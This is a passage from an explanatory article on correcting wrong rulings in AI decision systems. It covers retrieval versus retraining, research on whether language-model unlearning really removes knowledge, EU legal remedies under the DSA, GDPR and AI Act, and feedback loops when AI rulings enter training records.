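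| Model with general pre-training | Retrain, or try to make the model unlearn it | Usually impractical |

The first two methods of finding affected decisions work only if the operator keeps logs. With a good log, a housing office that discovers a wrong refusal can list every tenant whose application the system compared with that refusal and reopen those cases.

Correcting a retrieval system is simple in principle because the model's weights don't have to change. But a warning beside a bad ruling may not be enough. In the refund experiment described earlier, telling a model to set past outcomes aside left most of their effect in place. An office that has wrongly refused someone should therefore correct or remove the case. An overruled court decision can stay, as long as the system supplies the later ruling with it. Someone also has to look for other places the ruling appears, such as summaries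 of the case or other rulings that quote it.

A small model trained on labelled decisions may take only minutes to retrain. The office can then run its old applications through both versions. If the new model accepts 30 of 2,000 tenants whom the old one rejected, officials can review those 30 first. Some differences may come from randomness in training, but reviewing a few extra files does little harm.

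Developers can also plan for corrections before training a larger model. One technique splits the rulings into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines their answers. If 100,000 rulings are split into 20 equal groups, correcting one ruling means retraining one model, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. The work grows quickly with more mistakes. If 20 wrong rulings are scattered at random, about 13 of the 20 models will need retraining on average.

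### Does unlearning work?

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive for one ruling. Researchers have therefore developed approximate unlearning, which trains a model further to make it less likely to produce certain material while preserving its other abilities. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this often hides information without removing it.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the models' weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) likewise found that a small amount of further training could restore behavior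 that a model seemed to have lost.

Researchers now include such attacks in their tests. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) evaluates models that handle both images and text. It compresses the models, trains them on related material and searches their internal activity for traces of what they should have forgotten. When a compressed model answers more questions about the forgotten material, the evaluation counts this as recovery only if answers on comparable control material haven't changed by a similar amount.

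Some tests of unlearning may be too harsh. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that certain evaluations reteach the model the missing information, so a model can fail even if the unlearning worked. Newer unlearning methods may also do better. *TULIP* (2026), for example, chooses which layers of a model to target for each input.

Most of this research tests whether a model can still state a fact or reproduce a text. An institution that has made a wrong ruling needs to know whether the model will repeat the error in new cases. It hardly matters if the model can still report that the office refused a tenant in March, provided the model doesn't refuse the next one for the same reason. A good score on a standard unlearning benchmark wouldn't show this, but the office could test it directly by giving the model many variations of the tenant's case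 before and after the attempted correction.

For now, an institution that expects to correct its rulings would do better to have a language model retrieve them than to train the model on them. If it does train a model, it should keep a copy from before that training. When it finds a mistake, it can train again from that copy, using the corrected rulings, which takes far less computation than repeating all of pre-training.

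### What people can demand under EU law

The Digital Services Act has applied to platforms generally since February 17, 2024. When a platform gives its reasons for removing a post, it must say whether it used automation. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and they can't use software alone to decide the complaint. If a complaint shows that the removal was wrong, the platform must reverse it.

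A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, accepts appeals about Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, according to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*. After its first year, the centre called on national regulators to publicize the option on their websites and helplines (Appeals Centre Europe, 2025), which suggests that many users don't know about it.

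These rules would have required Facebook to restore the cartoon for each user who won a complaint, but they don't explicitly require a platform to check the bank entry behind a removal. Under other parts of the act, platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest must assess the risks their moderation systems pose to free expression. A regulator could use these duties to ask about a faulty bank, but they don't give users a way to get an entry deleted.

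The General Data Protection Regulation has applied to public agencies as well as companies since May 25, 2018. It restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, and when it allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human review. In December 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rules may therefore still apply to an agency when an official signs whatever the system recommends.

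In February 2025 the same court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. It suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. The housing office could tell the eleventh tenant that the system would have recommended acceptance if she had applied on time. She still wouldn't learn that the system had only seven of the ten earlier rulings.

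The regulation also lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and, in some circumstances, deleted. The tenant the office wrongly refused could ask it to correct her file, though the office might reply that the file accurately records what an official decided. The eleventh tenant has no right to change someone else's file, even if that file is the reason she didn't get rent support.

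Regulators can go further than individuals. In December 2024, the board of EU data protection authorities said that those authorities may order a developer to delete a dataset, or even a model, if the developer used personal data unlawfully. Such an order can cover the training record, but it doesn't address a wrong ruling that an office collected and used lawfully.

The AI Act deals with training data most directly. It classes as high-risk many systems that assess benefit claims, examine visa applications or help judges apply the law, but not ordinary content moderation. Developers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from, check it for bias, and make it representative and as free of errors as possible for its purpose. People seriously affected by a decision made with such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

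The act took effect on August 1, 2024, but most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for such systems until as late as December 2, 2027. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. People whom an agency refuses today therefore can't count on these protections.

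Regulators enforce the duties once they apply. A tenant could complain to a regulator that the office's training data left out a whole branch, but none of the three laws gives her a clear right to have another person's mistaken ruling removed from the data.

### When AI rulings join the record

Corrections get harder once a system's own decisions become part of the record. Suppose the housing office's system has three acceptances and four refusals, and recommends refusing the next 90 similar tenants. Officials follow every recommendation, and the office stores the results with the earlier rulings, so the system now has three acceptances and 94 refusals. When somebody enters the three acceptances from the paper files, the count becomes six to 94, and the system still recommends refusal. Entering them before the 90 new cases would have made the count six to four and reversed the recommendation.

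The 90 new refusals only repeat the system's first answer, without any new judgment about late applications. They bring refusals to 97% of the 97 rulings stored before that correction, which makes agreement look overwhelming. This feedback is more direct than in the urn model of policing, where officers had to discover a crime before the model added a ball.

AI decisions enter records in several ways. Machines already make most content moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board, and the Reddit logs mix bots' actions with people's. In other systems, such as the American Arbitration Association's, a person signs what the AI has drafted. If an archive recorded only the signature, the award would look like a human ruling even if the arbitrator had changed nothing. An official who sees an AI's recommendation before deciding may also follow it without thinking much about the case.

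The AI Act requires high-risk systems that keep learning while in use to limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into them. It is less clear that this covers an office that trains a new system every few years on the rulings made since the last one, though biased outputs from the old system could feed into the new one in much the same way.

It would help if the record of each ruling showed whether a person or a program decided, which version of the program was used, and whether the person saw its recommendation first. For a signed draft, the record could also include the AI's original text. A developer could then leave out the 90 copied refusals or give them less weight. If the office later found a fault in one version, it could identify and reopen every case that version had influenced.

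Marking a ruling as AI-made doesn't show whether it was right, and leaving every AI ruling out of the training data can create a new bias. Suppose a visa system automatically approves 600 routine applications out of 1,000 and sends the other 400 to officers, who approve 200. The overall approval rate is 80%, but the rate among the officers' rulings is 50%. A model trained only on those rulings would learn from the lower rate and would learn almost nothing about routine applications.

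The agency could avoid this by having officers decide a random sample of the routine applications, as Amsterdam could have done in its trial, and hiding the system's answer until they had decided. If officers decided 60 of the 600, the agency could count each of those rulings as ten when training the next system. The officers would have 15% more cases to decide.
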